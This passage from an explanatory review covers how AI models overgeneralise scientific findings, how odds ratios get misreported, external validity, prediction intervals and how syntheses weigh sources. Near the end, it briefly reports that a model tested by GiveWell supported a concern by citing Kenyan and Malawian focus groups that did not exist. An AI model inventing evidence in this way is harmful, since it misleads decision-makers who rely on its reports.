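Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with human experts, using 100 full medical papers that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for practising doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the papers, but the models' summaries were broader than the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

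Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the models were "five times more likely" to oversimplify findings, and the paper's abstract uses similar words. But the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, and the odds here are the number of broad summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. If half of the experts' summaries were broad, their odds would be 1 and the models' odds would be 4.85, so 83% of the models' summaries (4.85 / 5.85) would be broad. That is 1.7 times the experts' share, whereas five times their share would be 250%, which is impossible.

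The same odds ratio therefore corresponds to very different comparisons, depending on how common broad summaries are among the experts:

| Experts' broad summaries | Models' broad summaries | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 papers from the same four medical journals and found broad conclusions in 53.5% of them, with no evidence that *Journal Watch* summaries differed. Even 1.7 may be slightly too high, because the 2025 analysis compared summaries of the same paper, which tends to produce larger odds ratios than comparing overall shares.

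The paper reports that broad conclusions were 39 times more likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries than in the abstracts, but 39 is an odds ratio. Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts, and 39 times that rate would be an impossible 780% of the summaries. The paper's table gives 89% for the summaries, which is about 4.5 times the rate in the abstracts.

### Prompts and temperature

Asking for accuracy backfired, multiplying the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 across the models (interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of DeepSeek's summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, although DeepSeek did worse with it and LLaMA 3.3 did better.

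Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. They did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording of the request, so other requests for accuracy may not have the same effect.

They recommend having models report results in the past tense, but did not test this either. It would reduce the measured rate almost automatically, because the coders checked for tense, among other things. A summary in the past tense could still leave out the limits. For example, "Dulaglutide improved glycaemic control in young people with type 2 diabetes" omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

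Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made a larger difference. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries were broad at 0.7, about 19% would be broad at 0. But the team used a temperature of 0 for only 400 summaries, and many chat applications do not let users change the temperature.

### When a broader sentence is an error

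Peters and Chin-Yee counted any claim broader than the original text as an overgeneralisation, without assessing whether the evidence supported it. A summary they counted as an error could therefore be true. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* left out this qualification and reported that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

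In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that whether such a change is a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Abstracts are among the most tightly worded parts of a paper. In the discussion section, authors can interpret their results and explain why they matter, and readers often want a summary to do some of this too. Grawitch accepts that models depart from the wording of abstracts but argues that the study cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

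The two studies by Peters and Chin-Yee support part of this objection. In the same four journals, 20% of abstracts had broad conclusions, compared with 53.5% of full papers, so an abstract is an unusually strict standard. But the models' summaries of full papers were also broader than the papers (odds ratio 6.72), so the discussion sections do not account for all of the broadening.

The coding also gives equal weight to minor and serious changes. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would make a worse decision because of that change, yet it counts as much as omitting the doses and the time limit from the dulaglutide summary. A better test would record what each change removed and whether the evidence supported the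 new claim. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes a judgement of this kind for claims that a model retreats from, separating supported claims from overstated ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated some of these criticisms. They accept that broad claims are often justified and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for people outside the study. But they argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps to the scope of the text, because its authors may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence.

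For evidence synthesis, their strict standard is right while the reviewer or agent is still taking notes. In UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019), the psychologist Maureen Callanan suggests that generic language may suit a review of a whole literature better than a report of one study. Her suggestion holds only if the reviewer has first compared the conditions in each study.

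Suppose one trial found that a water treatment reduced diarrhoea in households visited weekly, and another found no effect in households that received no visits. An agent might summarise these findings as "the treatment reduces diarrhoea" and "the treatment does not reduce diarrhoea". Its notes would then contain a contradiction but omit the most likely explanation, which is the difference in visits.

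Deep research agents often summarise their own summaries. Each round can drop a condition, and an agent working only from its notes cannot restore one that an earlier round removed. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the 80 restricted abstracts (27.5%). If every round carried the same independent risk, the share broadened after *n* rounds would be 1 − 0.725ⁿ, which is 47% after two rounds and 62% after three. The real figures would probably be lower, because some findings are easier to broaden than others.

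### How often scientists do it

The *Journal Watch* experts kept to the scope of the papers they summarised, but the papers often went beyond their evidence. Callanan and three colleagues examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries. They also found that 73% of the articles did not mention the participants' race or ethnicity and 79% did not mention their income.

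*Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) notes that Callanan's team found no relationship between the size of a study and its use of generics. If researchers used generics only when they had strong evidence, generics would be more common in large studies. The paper also cites a review of 223 articles in a leading psychology journal, where about 94% of the studies had sampled only people in Western countries but 76% drew general conclusions.

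Medical researchers do this less consistently. In the review of 533 medical papers, the share with broad conclusions ranged from 19% in *JAMA* to 84% in *The Lancet*. The American Medical Association, which publishes *JAMA*, tells authors to limit their conclusions to the population their sample represents, so editorial rules may explain part of the difference. Papers with broad conclusions did not have larger or more nationally diverse samples. Of those that generalised beyond the national population studied, only about 10% reported anything that might justify doing so.

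Ordinary memory may contribute. In one experiment that Peters, Krauss and Braganza describe, people tried to memorise statements about invented animals and misremembered 63.5% of the statements containing "many" as generics. In another, people tended to accept a generic as true even when they knew that only a minority of the animals had the feature, while people who were given the generic expected more than 90% of the animals to have it. A writer could therefore use a generic for something true of 30% of a group, and a reader could take it to be true of almost the whole group.

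Specialists may be less likely to misread one another. Lemeire argues in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* that the meaning of a generic depends on the discipline. "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared Americans' average estimate with the true level. A social scientist would understand that the title is about an average, but an outsider might think it describes most individual Americans.

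Authors also seldom state a finding's conditions in the same sentence as the finding. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that fewer than 5% of claims stated a condition. A model that copies a claim word for word may still lose its conditions, because they are elsewhere in the paper.

### Possible causes and newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee think that models may pick up the habit from human writing, much of which contains generics. Later training may reinforce it, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer confident answers that seem to apply widely, the models will learn to write them. Peters and Chin-Yee add that this training can disrupt skills a model learned earlier.

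They expected models still in development to broaden claims less, and ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a research preview, fits this prediction. However, its share was only five percentage points below DeepSeek's with the plain prompt. Anthropic also uses human preferences to train Claude, so ratings alone do not explain why some models broaden claims more than others.

A later experiment provides mixed evidence about the role of raters. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The respondents rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

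Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points lower and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them about 0.3 points higher and DeepSeek about 0.5 points higher. If a model interprets generics this broadly, the generics it writes may be a poor way to summarise a limited result.

The team also asked which wording would best report a typical finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of the people, and wrote in one answer that hedging "can dilute the message". Most people (64%) preferred "this study suggests". This fits poorly with the theory that models learned to generalise from human raters, although choosing how to word a scientific result is a different task from rating a chatbot's answer.

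DeepSeek also usually preferred "this study suggests", even though an earlier version had broadened the findings in many of its summaries in the 2025 study. A model's stated preference may therefore be a poor guide to how it summarises.

There is little direct evidence on how newer models summarise. Grawitch gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the three prompts and Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and the summaries did not reliably broaden the article's findings. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal. It was also unusually easy, because the article repeatedly warns against the error being tested.

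*Faithful by Design* (2026) suggests that related problems persist, at least in the three models it covers. One annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial records and AI summaries for faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims, which the annotator could not trace to the trial record. This category includes more than dropped limits, and one person's scores are limited evidence. The scores were similar for all three intended audiences, so telling a model who will read the summary may not be enough to keep its claims within the evidence.

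## Applying findings to other regions and interventions

An official in Malawi who reads an accurate summary of a Kenyan chlorine trial still has to judge whether the result would hold in Malawi. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated families in the trial comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them comparable with Malawian families. This is the problem of external validity. AI research assistants face it constantly, because users seldom ask about the exact place, people and version of a programme that researchers have tested.

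### What has to carry over

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that the public, and sometimes researchers, trust randomised trials too much. Part of their argument is that a treatment depends on support factors, the circumstances it needs to work. Conditional cash transfers, for example, pay families whose children attend school or visit a clinic. The payments help only if parents want the money and do not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, and if a nearby school or clinic has enough staff to do its job. These conditions hold in many countries, which explains why the programmes have worked there, but paying people to visit a clinic cannot make their children healthier where there is no functioning clinic.

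The average effect in a trial depends on how common the support factors are among the participants. Two places have the same average effect only if these factors have the same net effect on average, and there is usually no reason to expect that. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how cash transfers affected school attendance. All but four were positive, but they ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. These estimates are decent evidence that cash transfers tend to increase attendance, but very poor evidence of how large the effect would be in another country.

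Repeating a trial does not remove the difficulty of applying its findings elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, until he kills it on Christmas Day. The chicken had plenty of consistent data but did not understand why the farmer was feeding it. In the same way, ten successful trials in similar villages are good evidence about another such village, but much weaker evidence about a city.

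Deaton and Cartwright accept that extrapolation is sometimes reasonable, but they object to treating it as the default. Careless wording encourages people to do this. One of J-PAL's policy summaries concluded that cash transfers "can increase school enrolment and attendance". This is true if transfers have done so even once, but most readers will take it to mean that they probably would elsewhere.

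### The average effect and its spread

Meta-analysts usually allow for differences between places with the random-effects model. It assumes that each trial *i* has its own true effect θᵢ, that the observed result yᵢ differs from θᵢ only by chance, and that the true effects vary around an average μ:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean a and variance b. The standard error σᵢ measures the chance error in trial *i*, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. If τ is zero, the treatment works equally well in every setting.

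A confidence interval shows how precisely the trials have located the average μ. It is the estimated mean ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error of that mean. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in one new setting is likely to lie, so it has to include the spread between settings as well:

mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

Suppose that 20 equally precise trials of a water treatment give a mean log risk ratio of −0.20, with an SE of 0.05 and a τ of 0.20.

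| Question | Calculation on the log scale | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average effect? | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| How uncertain is that average? | −0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| What might the effect be in a new setting? | −0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 + 0.0025) | 0.55 to 1.23 |

The confidence interval shows that the treatment prevents illness on average, but not how much its effect varies between places. Under this model, there is a 17% chance that it does nothing or causes harm in the next place. Running more trials like these would hardly improve the prediction. Even an infinite number would only reduce SE to zero, and the prediction interval would still run from 0.55 to 1.21. To predict better, researchers would have to find out why the effects differ.

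The multiplier 1.96 is a simplification that suits large numbers of trials. In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) use a somewhat larger multiplier that depends on the number of trials. For 20 trials it is 2.09, which widens the interval to 0.53 to 1.26. Siemens and colleagues also suggest reporting how often a worthwhile effect should occur. For example, in 16 studies, having the same midwives care for a woman throughout pregnancy and birth reduced caesarean sections by 9% on average (risk ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.84 to 0.99, prediction interval 0.74 to 1.12). They counted a reduction of at least 20% as important, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and expected one in only 9.4% of comparable studies.

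The difference between the two intervals often matters. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues recalculated Cochrane meta-analyses from 2009 to 2013 for *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2016), and found 479 with a statistically significant average effect and some sign of real differences between studies. In 72.4% of these, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect. In 20.3%, it also included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

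Prediction intervals are imprecise when there are few trials, and they depend on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. They also apply only to settings similar to those in the trials, as IntHout and colleagues point out. Researchers tend to run trials where they have willing partners and reachable households, so a remote district may not count as similar. Conditions can also change over time, a concern that GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) raises about bed nets. For a very unusual place, even the interval of 0.55 to 1.23 could be too narrow.

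Reviews more often report I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences instead of chance. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026) warns that authors often misread it as the size of those differences. If a set of huge trials has a τ of 0.02 and standard errors of 0.005, I² is 94%, although the true effects are practically identical. In a set of small trials with a τ of 0.20 and standard errors of 0.40, I² is only 20%, although the true effects range from a large benefit to harm.

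I² is still useful for estimating τ when a review does not report τ. If the *K* trials are about equally precise, τ² is roughly I² × K × SE². In the water example, I² is 80%, so τ² is 0.80 × 20 × 0.05² = 0.04 and τ is 0.20. An AI agent could do this calculation instantly if its notes still contained I² and the number of trials.

### How far development results generalise

Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how well the results of development programmes predict one another. The data came from AidGrade, an organisation that Vivalt founded to collect such results, and covered 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, including bed nets, school meals and microfinance. For the median combination of programme and outcome, Vivalt estimated that someone who knew only the existing results would correctly predict the direction of the effect in a similar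 study 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Predicting the size of the effect was harder. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 2.15 times the average effect, again for the median combination. If a programme raised attendance by 10 percentage points on average, a prediction for a new place would typically be off by more than 20 points. The results in the final article seem to be slightly worse. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives the article's figures as 61% for the direction and an error of about 249% for the size.

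Programmes differed widely around these medians, so no single rule about whether findings apply elsewhere fits them all. The chance of predicting the right direction of effect reached 90% for only a few pairs of programme and outcome, including bed nets and malaria, cash transfers and enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, it was barely above 50% for most outcomes. A likely reason is that a treated net kills or blocks mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while the effect of a loan depends on what the borrower does with it and on the local economy.

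Chance accounted for only 9% of the variation between results, so larger trials would not have made them much more consistent. The organisation running the programme mattered more. Vivalt (2020) found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for sample size. Deaton and Cartwright mention an experiment in Kenya in which a charity and the government ran the same intervention in parallel, and the government's version also had a smaller effect. This is a problem for evidence synthesis because charities and universities run many of the trials, while the people asking the questions often work in ministries.

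An intervention can have a disappointing result in a new place because earlier published results overstated its effect, rather than because the place is different. *Generalisability* describes DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes to letters or forms that encourage people to take something up. Nudges increased take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American government units. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, in which journals print the successes and leave out the failures, so most of the missing effect had probably never existed.

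Vivalt's percentages apply to someone who knows nothing about the new setting, and knowing more can help. Adjusting for the most informative feature of the studies cut the variance between settings (τ²) from 0.36 to 0.12 for deworming's effect on children's weight, but only from 0.0031 to 0.0029 for cash transfers' effect on attendance. The deworming result probably overstates the improvement, because Vivalt had only nine studies and chose the feature that fitted them best. Vivalt's team had recorded many other features of programmes and participants, but the data were often too sparse to use.

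### Adjusting for a different population

When studies do report results by group, reviewers can adjust for effect modifiers, which are features of people or places that change how large an effect is. They take the effect in each group from the trials and weight it by the size of that group in the new place:

effect in the new place = Σ (effect in group *z*) × (share of group *z* in the new place)

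Suppose a treatment reduces the risk of illness by 10 percentage points in high-risk groups and by 1 point in low-risk groups. If 80% of the people in the trials were at high risk, the average reduction in the trials will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 points. In a region where only 20% are at high risk, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points. A report that gives 8.2 for this region overstates the benefit almost threefold, even though the trials were sound and the agent copied the number correctly.

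Part of the problem can come from the choice of scale. Suppose that 50% of high-risk people and 5% of low-risk people would fall ill without treatment, and that the treatment prevents a fifth of cases in both groups. The risk then falls to 40% in the high-risk group and 4% in the low-risk group, the same drops of 10 points and 1 point as before. The risk ratio of 0.80 applies unchanged in the new region, and only the percentage points need adjusting. It is therefore often safer for a report to give a relative effect and apply it to the local level of risk. But relative effects can also differ between places, as the water example showed.

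Deaton and Cartwright point out that reweighting works only if the groups capture all the features that change the effect, both places have data on those features, and the treatment works the same way in both. The formula also needs an effect for every group. If none of the trials included low-risk people, the figure of 1 point would be missing and someone would have to guess it. Anyone planning a programme in the tropics would have the same problem if all the trials took place in cold climates.

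### When a transfer is justified

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on applying findings elsewhere lists "threats", or things that might go wrong. Listing threats makes a researcher look careful and avoids the criticism that comes with stating each assumption under which a result would carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to supply those assumptions, which they call "licenses to transport".

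Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows show what causes what. The researcher then marks every variable whose causes might work differently in the two places. By leaving a variable unmarked, the researcher claims that its causes work the same way in both. Algebraic rules then determine whether trial results from one place, combined with non-experimental data from the other, are enough to calculate the effect there. If they are, the rules also produce the formula. The reweighting formula above is the simplest case.

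In one of their examples, someone wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, reweighting the results by age gives the right answer. If nobody recorded age, but both cities have scores for language skills, which tend to go with age without affecting the treatment, the right approach depends on why the scores differ. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result already applies, and adjusting it would introduce an error. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

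The features that are easy for an AI agent to find, such as national income or the share of people in rural areas, are often stand-ins for the ones that matter. An agent might adjust a result on water treatment for income when the effect actually depends on how dirty the water is. The adjustment would look sophisticated but could make the estimate worse.

The programme itself changes some features, such as whether a household's water contains chlorine. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, show that these features need different weights that reflect how people in the new place respond to the treatment. For chlorine dispensers in Malawi, the important figure would be the share of households that would use them, which Evidence Action's monitoring greatly overestimated.

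In other cases, no formula can give the effect in the new place from the available kinds of data, however large the samples. This can happen when an unmeasured factor influences both the outcome and the feature on which the places differ. Bareinboim and Pearl add that nobody can justify applying a finding from one place to another without knowing what the two places share.

Deaton and Cartwright object that this approach gives up an advantage of randomised trials. Researchers value trials because they can estimate an effect without knowing the full causal structure behind it, but here they need that structure to apply the result elsewhere. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects the diagrams to settle the matter, but it applies to every other way of extrapolating too. Quoting the trial average without comment means assuming that nothing important differs between the settings. If the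 report states that assumption, someone who knows Malawi can at least disagree with it.

### Different interventions under one label

A similar error occurs when a synthesis treats different interventions as one. Pearl and Bareinboim note that predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from trials of another is a special case of the problem they solve for applying findings from one place to another. The versions usually differ in dose, delivery, or what the comparison group received.

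When GiveWell asked AI models to criticise its research, one pointed out that GiveWell's calculations treated chlorine as either present or absent, regardless of dose. GiveWell's staff already knew of the problem, but it was not in the documents they had supplied. The share of germs killed depends on both the concentration of chlorine and how long it is in contact with the water, so 0.5 milligrams per litre for an hour can kill as many as 1.0 for half an hour. The taste, which puts people off, depends only on the concentration. Two programmes could therefore kill the same share of germs but differ in how many people drink the water. The example also shows that AI models can notice when an analysis treats different versions of an intervention as the same, if someone asks them to look for faults.

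Even careful reviews can combine interventions that were delivered in different ways. Siemens and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure, some in clinics, some at home and some in both. On a questionnaire where lower scores mean a better quality of life, the average change was −7.4 points, and the prediction interval ran from about −20 to +5. "Exercise programmes improve quality of life" fairly describes the average, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between a clinic programme and a home one.

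The comparison group is the easiest of these details to overlook, because it is not part of the intervention's name. Suppose that 20% of children in a village fall ill when they drink untreated water, 14% when their families boil it, and 12% when their families use chlorine. A trial of chlorination would find a benefit of 8 percentage points if the comparison families drank untreated water, but only 2 points if they boiled it, and a database would list either one under chlorination.

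Merging different versions of an intervention can also produce an average that matches none of them. In the example with 20 trials, suppose that ten tested a device that doses water automatically and had a true log risk ratio of −0.40, while the other ten tested a single handout of chlorine bottles and had a true log risk ratio of 0. The mean is still −0.20 and τ is still 0.20. But the device prevents a third of cases and the handout prevents none, so neither has the 18% reduction that the synthesis would report. The prediction interval of 0.55 to 1.23 is also misleading, because neither version has an effect near either end. An official who relied on the average and bought the cheaper handout would prevent no cases.

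Analysing each version of an intervention separately can leave too few trials in each group to detect an effect. A sensible compromise is to pool the trials and then use meta-regression, which relates each study's result to its features, to test whether the versions differ. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, found that human researchers underuse meta-regression even when they have enough studies for it.

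League tables of programmes can reflect differences between the places studied as well as between the programmes. Deaton and Cartwright discuss one by J-PAL, which estimated how many extra years of education each programme bought for $100. The estimate was 11.91 years for deworming, from a study in Kenya, and 0.23 years for a programme in the Dominican Republic that changed how families perceived the returns to education. With one study of each in different countries, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the programmes. Deep research agents readily produce tables like this, since users often ask which option is best.

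### What human reviews leave out

AI systems learn from and search a literature in which reviewers seldom report prediction intervals. In *Meta-analysis prediction intervals are under reported in sport and exercise medicine*, Borg, Impellizzeri and colleagues (2024) screened 1,500 articles from leading journals and found 866 that used a random-effects model. They estimated that 1.7% of those in sports medicine and 3.9% of those in general medicine reported a prediction interval. They could calculate the missing interval for 220 of the sports medicine articles. The prediction intervals were 3.4 times as wide as the confidence intervals, and in 60% of these articles they led to a different conclusion.

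Cochrane supports prediction intervals and has built them into its review software, so they may become more common. In late 2025, however, Siemens and colleagues found that most researchers had still not adopted them. Many reviewers also misinterpret the results they do report. According to *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, an article in the *BMJ*, people often read a pooled result the same way whichever model produced it, treating an average of differing effects as a single effect that holds everywhere.

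### What happens in AI syntheses

An agent that summarises such a review faithfully will therefore usually report the average effect without showing how much the effect varies between settings. The abstract gives only 0.82 (0.74 to 0.90), where the interval shows the uncertainty in the average. The agent would have to notice that the user needs the likely range of effects in a new setting, and then calculate it. This is even harder if the agent has already dropped the qualifiers on individual findings from its notes.

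The best available evidence on overly broad conclusions comes from Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. They tested eight AI models and agents from 2025 on questions taken from 268 recent Cochrane reviews, blocked access to the reviews, and compared the answers with the reviewers' conclusions. One common fault was drawing overly broad conclusions that did not distinguish between outcomes. When they examined 20 agent logs more closely, they found synthesis errors in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. The source errors also led to conclusions broader than the Cochrane reviews supported. Twenty logs are a small sample, and newer models score somewhat higher on the benchmark overall.

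None of these results show how often an AI synthesis applies a finding to the wrong region, or whether it does so more often for poor countries than for rich ones. Jung and colleagues scored each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the Cochrane review. A finding extended to an unstudied region would count as unsupported, as would an invented number or a claim about the wrong outcome. Peters and Chin-Yee's count of broad summaries also does not separate errors about region from other errors, and the tests of searching and screening do not show which countries' studies the tools missed.

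If a user asks about Malawi and the search finds only Kenyan trials, the agent can still write a fluent answer about Malawi, because nothing in its basic process of searching and reading requires it to say that the evidence comes from Kenya. Some systems have also invented local evidence. In 2025, one of the models that GiveWell tested raised a reasonable concern that free chlorine might discourage investment in piped water, but supported it by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that did not exist. Readers would probably have found the concern more convincing because the evidence seemed to come from the relevant countries.

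It is often right to use evidence from elsewhere, as long as the report discloses this and widens the interval. If there is no local trial, the best starting point is the pooled mean with its prediction interval. If there is one, the random-effects model can be used to combine its result with the pooled mean, as Vivalt sets out. The estimate for that place is the average of the two, with the local result weighted by 1/σ² and the pooled mean by 1/τ².

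Suppose a Malawian trial found no effect (a log risk ratio of 0, with a standard error of 0.10) and the pooled mean from elsewhere is −0.20 with a τ of 0.20. The weights are 100 and 25, so the estimate for Malawi is (100 × 0 + 25 × −0.20) / 125 = −0.04, a reduction of about 4%. If the local trial were smaller, with a standard error of 0.20, the weights would be equal and the estimated reduction would be about 10%. An agent that reported either the pooled reduction of 18% or the local finding of no effect would be giving little or no weight to the other evidence. The calculation treats the pooled mean and τ as known exactly, so the real uncertainty is a little larger.

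AI systems may also help fix the underlying shortage of data. BITSS's *Evidence Aggregation* describes DEVIDENCE, a project by two American research centres that uses language models to extract treatment effects from development studies, a task that takes a trained person five or six hours per study. The project records how each study defined and measured its variables, and scholars from low- and middle-income countries check the results. It then converts similar measures to a common scale. This could reveal differences between interventions or hide them, depending on how strictly the project defines "similar". The project has not yet published results.

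A direct test of geographic error would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a question with trials from several regions, hide those from one region, and ask an agent about that region. They could then check whether the report says its evidence comes from elsewhere, whether its stated range of effects is wide enough to include the hidden results, and whether it invents local evidence. Human reviewers should get the same incomplete set of trials, since their published reviews suggest that many of them would also omit the range.

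## Weighing sources that differ in quality or disagree

Studies can disagree even when they test the same intervention in similar places. Some are larger or better designed than others, and several papers may describe the same trial. A reviewer has to decide how much each source should count, and so does an AI agent, even if nobody has told it how.

### How reviewers weigh studies

The crudest method is vote counting, which means counting the studies that found a clear effect and those that did not, then going with the majority. Kremer and colleagues pooled 15 trials of water treatment. Only three showed a clear reduction in deaths on their own, so a vote count would go 12 to 3 against treatment, but the pooled results show 28% lower odds of death with treatment.

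A hypothetical example shows why vote counting fails. Suppose that a water treatment reduces cases of diarrhoea by 18% (a log risk ratio of −0.20) and that ten trials each measure this with a standard error (SE) of 0.15. Each trial then has about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, so usually only two or three of the ten will. The chance that a majority will is under 3%, compared with 17% if there were only three trials, so in this case vote counting gets worse as evidence accumulates. A pooled estimate, however, becomes more precise as trials are added. The average of all ten results has a standard error of 0.15/√10 = 0.047, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.90 around a risk ratio of 0.82.

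When trials differ in size, the basic method weights each one by its precision:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Suppose one large trial (SE 0.05) finds no effect and ten small ones (SE 0.20 each) all find 35% fewer cases, just enough for each to be statistically significant. Counting trials favours the treatment ten to one. But the large trial has a weight of 400 and the small ones have 25 each, or 250 together, so the pooled reduction is only 15%. A random-effects model spreads the weight more evenly, and with a τ of 0.20 the reduction would be 30%. A careful reviewer would report this difference and ask why the small trials found a larger effect. Often the reason is that small trials with disappointing results were never published.

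These weights account only for chance. If a trial's staff steered healthier families into the treated group, enrolling more families would make the result more precise but still wrong. Reviewers therefore also consider each study's design and rate its risk of bias, the likelihood that flaws in the methods distorted the result. They may then leave out the weakest studies, compare the results with and without them, or express less certainty in the conclusion.

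Independence matters as much as quality. If the errors of *n* equally precise results have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth only this many independent results:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten papers with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and ten papers about a single trial provide only as much as one. In the first example, a single trial with a standard error of 0.15 has a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.10, which includes no effect. An agent that mistook ten papers about that trial for ten trials would report an interval of 0.75 to 0.90, making a doubtful result look convincing. Reviewers try to prevent this mistake by matching papers to trials, using registration numbers, locations, dates and numbers of participants.

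### Repeated text

Language models have no built-in step for checking whether two passages are independent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models handle conflicting passages. They wrote pairs of tables about invented people, places and products, with the two tables in each pair differing in one fact. They attributed each table to an invented source and asked the models a multiple-choice question about that fact. When each answer had one table supporting it, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, which is a sensible default when nothing else is known.

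Researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and varied how the claim appeared. The preference for the government source did not hold when the claim was repeated.

| Social media claim | Average shift in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
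| One table naming two users | 6 points | Government |

The models responded strongly to how often a claim's text appeared and only slightly to how many sources supported it. A careful reviewer would do nearly the opposite, ignoring a second copy from the same user and giving a claim made by two users the same weight whether it appeared in one table or two.

People have a similar weakness. Schuster and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a statement as more accurate after hearing it just one more time, and one in which this effect outweighed the credibility of the source. Systematic reviewers are partly protected because the protocol requires them to list the studies, which makes duplicates fairly easy to spot.

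Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better. In one small model, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. These tests used short multiple-choice questions about fictional facts, which the models answered without reasoning step by step. Current research agents may do better, but they work on the open web, where several sites may carry the same press release.

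Majorities can also mislead when an agent checks its own work. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran agents eight times on each question and compared ways of combining the runs. On BrowseComp, the set of hard fact-finding questions, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash was right 27% of the time. Taking the most common of the eight answers raised this to only 33%, although at least one run had found the right answer for 59% of the questions. A model that searched the evidence in the runs reached 56%. Here too, the evidence behind an answer was a much better guide than how often the answer came up, although this is only an analogy to weighing trials, because runs of one agent are not studies.

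### The order and mix of studies

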